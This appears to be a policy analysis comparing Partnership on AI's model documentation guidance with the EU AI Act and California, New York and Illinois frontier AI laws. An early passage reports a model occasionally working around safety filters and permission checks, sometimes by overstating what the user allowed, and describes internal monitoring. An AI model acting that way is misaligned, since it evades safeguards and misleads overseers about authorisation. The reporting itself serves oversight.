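PAI asks for no public report on a model that stays inside the company, but some companies now publish information about internal use. In a section on internal use in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that its framework requires safeguards even there, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act alone. The company encrypted copies of the model and ran alignment tests that could block its use. At first it also restricted who could use Astra as a coding agent. An automated system monitors the model whenever it uses tools and alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any internal work that did not meet these rules until it complied.

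OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on internal use. Mowshowitz's only comment on it was that the controls are similar to those for outside users. Anthropic reports some monitoring results as well as rules. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, it found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

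All this information came out when the models did. Staff had already used the models for some time, so the public learned about the risks of internal use after the company had taken them. If a company never released a model, it might never publish a system card for it.

Anthropic's risk reports partly solve this problem because they assess the company's overall risk and can be published without a new model. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It explained in the next system card that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The public version of the report has redactions.

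METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

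## Which models must be documented under the law

The EU and California already require some of the documents that companies publish about their models, and New York and Illinois will start to in 2027. These laws apply to models mainly based on how much computation went into training them, and companies with high revenue have the most obligations under the state laws. PAI's guidance is instead based on what a model can do and how people get access to it, so it covers some models that the laws don't.

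### PAI's comparison of eight frameworks

In October 2024, before any of the three state laws existed, PAI published Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a comparison of government and international rules on documenting foundation models. The two read eight frameworks, consulted experts from companies, civil society and universities, and tested their early conclusions in an online workshop. They wanted to know how easily a company could follow several frameworks at once and whether the frameworks were converging on good practice.

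The table shows what they compared. The large numbers count the calculations, or operations, that go into training a model.

| Framework | Binding on developers? | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Partly | "Dual-use" models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences |
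| Risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency | No | AI systems, with a supplement on generative AI |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | No | "The most advanced AI systems" |
| Seoul commitments | No | Models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| OECD AI Principles | No | AI systems |
| Council of Europe convention | No, only on countries that ratify it | AI systems |
| UK white paper | No | AI systems, sector by sector |

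The frameworks broadly agreed that developers should document a model's architecture, training data, capabilities, tests and suitable uses. Howell and Ifayemi found no serious conflicts between the frameworks, but they thought this unsurprising because most of the texts had so little detail; requirements as vague as providing "meaningful information" are unlikely to conflict.

The differences were mostly about who gets the information. For example, the EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, while the Hiroshima code recommends that they document their datasets but doesn't specify that they should publish the documentation. The EU also requires developers to report serious incidents to its AI Office, whereas the code only recommends keeping records of them.

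Howell and Ifayemi included PAI's guidance for comparison. None of the eight frameworks had a close equivalent of the pre-systems card. The nearest equivalents were notices that developers of the largest models had to send to the European Commission or the US Department of Commerce.

Their first recommendation was that governments agree on which models need extra rules, since shared thresholds would make everything else easier to align. They also wanted the EU and the G7 to develop their codes together, and standards bodies to prioritize common formats for documentation, especially of datasets. They warned against agreeing on a "lowest common denominator".

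This is sensible advice, though PAI's guidance doesn't follow all of it. The guidance sets no numerical threshold, and its baseline for frontier models leaves out dataset documentation, which the people PAI consulted thought would be particularly useful to standardise. Howell and Ifayemi acknowledge that the comparison covers mostly rich Western countries. It also includes no Chinese rules.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. That left the EU AI Act as the only one of the eight with binding rules for developers, until American states began to pass their own.

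### What the laws require

| Law | Trigger | Main documents at release | Who receives them | Deadline for incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose models | As a guide, over 10²³ operations and able to produce language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation; information for developers; training data summary | AI Office and national authorities on request; developers; the public | None |
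| EU, models with "systemic risk" | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The same, plus a safety report under the code of practice | The same; the safety report goes to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; large companies add risk summaries | The public | 15 days |
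| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | The public | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | The public | 72 hours |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

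The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties: keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The technical documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU therefore requires some of PAI's key ingredients, but in documentation that officials see rather than the public.

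The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can use other adequate means instead.

**California.** SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, lists only a few items for the basic transparency report. This report describes a new model, unlike PAI's usage transparency report. The developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

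A company counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large company must also publish a safety framework and include in each transparency report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

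The required disclosures do not include compute, parameters, architecture, training data or energy use. A company could therefore comply with California's law without publishing any of PAI's key ingredients. The 2026 system cards also omit this information, but the practice of omitting it predates the law.

California lets developers redact more than PAI does, but it has stricter rules for how they do it. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Unlike PAI, California requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

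New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some differences remain in the text from the New York State Senate (2026). Large companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, while California's law only requires them to describe how they approach it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and can consider requiring further publications.

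The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual audit from 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company, give it access to the unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. PAI has no comparable requirement. Its guideline on third-party inspection covers giving information to outsiders, but not having anyone check that the provider did what it promised.

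The date when transparency reports become compulsory in Illinois is less clear. The clause has no date of its own, so it may apply from 2027 with the rest of the Act. But a large company's risk summaries depend on a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028.

The state laws also define an incident much more precisely than PAI does, and quite narrowly. They cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", injury or death resulting from theft of the model's weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

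If someone attacked a hospital with malware that a chatbot had written, the chatbot's developer would probably not have to report the attack in any of the three states, because a person directed it. PAI does not define "critical incidents", so the term could include such an attack.

### Two models under every scheme

The first example is the small biology model that predicts how mutations change a virus. The second is a large general-purpose model from a well-funded company with few customers. It took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the company has $200 million in annual revenue and offers the model through an API.

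| Scheme | Small biology model | Large model, $200 million in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAI | Advanced: 19 guidelines if open or behind an API | 22 guidelines if frontier, 19 if advanced |
| EU | Probably outside the rules for general-purpose models | Systemic risk: full documentation |
| California, New York, Illinois | Not covered | Basic transparency report and incident reports, but no framework or risk summaries |

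The laws don't cover the biology model because it is far below the states' size threshold and has a narrow purpose. The state laws cover only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The EU's rule of thumb requires a model to produce language, or images or video from text, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. A bigger version of the biology model would probably still fall outside these rules.

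The revoked executive order came closer to covering small biological models, because its compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower than for others, but it could still miss a small enough model. PAI's question about biological attacks identifies such a model regardless of size, if the provider answers honestly.

The EU has no revenue threshold, so the second model's developer has the same duties there as Google. In the three states, its revenue is below the threshold, so it must publish the basic report but doesn't have to tell the public anything about catastrophic risk. Any statement it does make about such risks must not be materially false or misleading.

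The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, which can pay up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois. For a company just over the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The small company in the example must legally publish its report, but the civil penalty clauses don't apply to it if it publishes nothing.

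Sparing small companies makes less sense here than it does when the work is costly and the risk is low. The danger from a model doesn't depend on how much its developer earned last year, and a company that can afford a training run of this size can afford to summarise its own risk tests. California's legislators partly accepted this point, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require more legislation.

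### Open models and the EU exemption

The EU exempts some open-source models from two of the four duties for general-purpose models. *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lifts the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform downstream developers if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence. The copyright policy and the public summary of training data remain compulsory. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

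PAI does not make the EU's exception for open models. In principle, it asks for more as a model becomes more widely available. It asks providers of open advanced models for documentation for downstream developers, one of the two things the EU waives.

The exemption is reasonable for size and architecture, which downloaders can see for themselves. To qualify, the provider must also publish information on how to use the model. The EU was right to keep requiring a summary of training data. But the exemption covers the provider's test results, which are part of the technical documentation. The weights don't reveal these results, and developers who build on an open model particularly need them, so PAI's guidance is better on this point.

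The largest open models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, have the same EU duties as closed ones. The state laws have no open-source exemption. They define deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. PAI also asks less of research releases, regardless of who makes them, so a company's research demonstration could qualify too.

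### Models that stay inside the company

PAI and the state laws agree on public documents about individual models. PAI asks for no public report on models in closed development, and the state laws require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as making it available.

The states require companies to report more to the government. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models. Its published safety framework must also explain how it manages those risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must report critical incidents during internal use just as it must report any others.

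An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models, but later amendments required confidential summaries instead, according to the California Legislature. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. The public will get only anonymised incident totals in annual reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

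PAI could usefully add a confidential report like this to its closed frontier tier. But the state laws require only a summary of assessments the company has already made, so a company whose framework requires few assessments may have little to send.

In the EU, a company must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk, which could be well before release. This gives officials some early warning, which PAI also wanted the pre-systems card to provide, but the notice contains much less than a plan for training and testing.

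### Numbers or descriptions

With a compute threshold, a company knows before it starts training whether the law will apply. The threshold also leaves less room for argument. Under SB 53, whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model would depend on its training compute rather than on OpenAI's own definition.

Outsiders still can't easily check the number, because few companies disclose their training compute and the state laws don't require them to. New York and Illinois partly solve this by requiring large developers to register and by publishing a list of those that have. PAI has no equivalent for its tiers.

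Fixed thresholds also go out of date, because ordinary models eventually cross them and better methods make dangerous models possible below them. Howell and Ifayemi note that researchers dispute whether compute is a good measure of risk, and that some who defend it would combine it with other measures. The state laws address one weakness of the measure by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but they don't count the compute a model uses when it answers.

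The models these laws cover can change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify them. The legislature would have to make any change. The European Commission can change its own threshold and can designate models that fall below it.

PAI's descriptions don't need to be amended as models change, and they can cover a small model with one dangerous ability. But each provider decides how they apply to its own models.

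For general-purpose models, the best of these designs is the EU's, which combines a numerical threshold with a power to designate models. The threshold covers most large models without debate, and officials can correct it when it is wrong. Its main weakness is that it misses narrow models, such as the biology model. Lawmakers could fix that by adding a separate test, for narrow models too, that covers a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. PAI's questions would be a useful starting point, but a law would need to make them more exact and let someone other than the developer answer them.

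PAI's hope for common thresholds has only partly come true. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. But the EU's threshold for its strictest duties is one-tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations needs full documentation in Europe and none under the state laws. Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ, so a company that wants one procedure everywhere will have to meet the shortest deadline.

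### Whether lawmakers drew on PAI

None of the three state laws mentions PAI. California's legislators credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Governor Newsom set up that group after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, another analysis of the 2025 bill, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. New York and Illinois then used much of California's wording.

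In November 2024, soon after the first draft of Europe's code of practice came out, Partnership on AI (PAI) offered its guidance to the drafters. It advised them to tailor the rules to the type of model and release, and to cover companies other than model providers. There is no sign that the drafters credited PAI.

PAI's guidance and the laws all call for intended uses, test results and incident reports. But these ideas were common by 2023, and many companies already had their own safety policies and system cards. The legislatures of California and New York both cite the frameworks that major developers had voluntarily published as an existing best practice, so the laws were more likely modeled on the companies' own policies than on PAI's tiers.

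PAI's guidance could still gain some legal relevance. All three states require large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate industry-consensus best practices. A company could cite PAI's guidance in its framework, and would then face penalties for not following that framework. But without a public list of adopters, it is hard to call the guidance a consensus.
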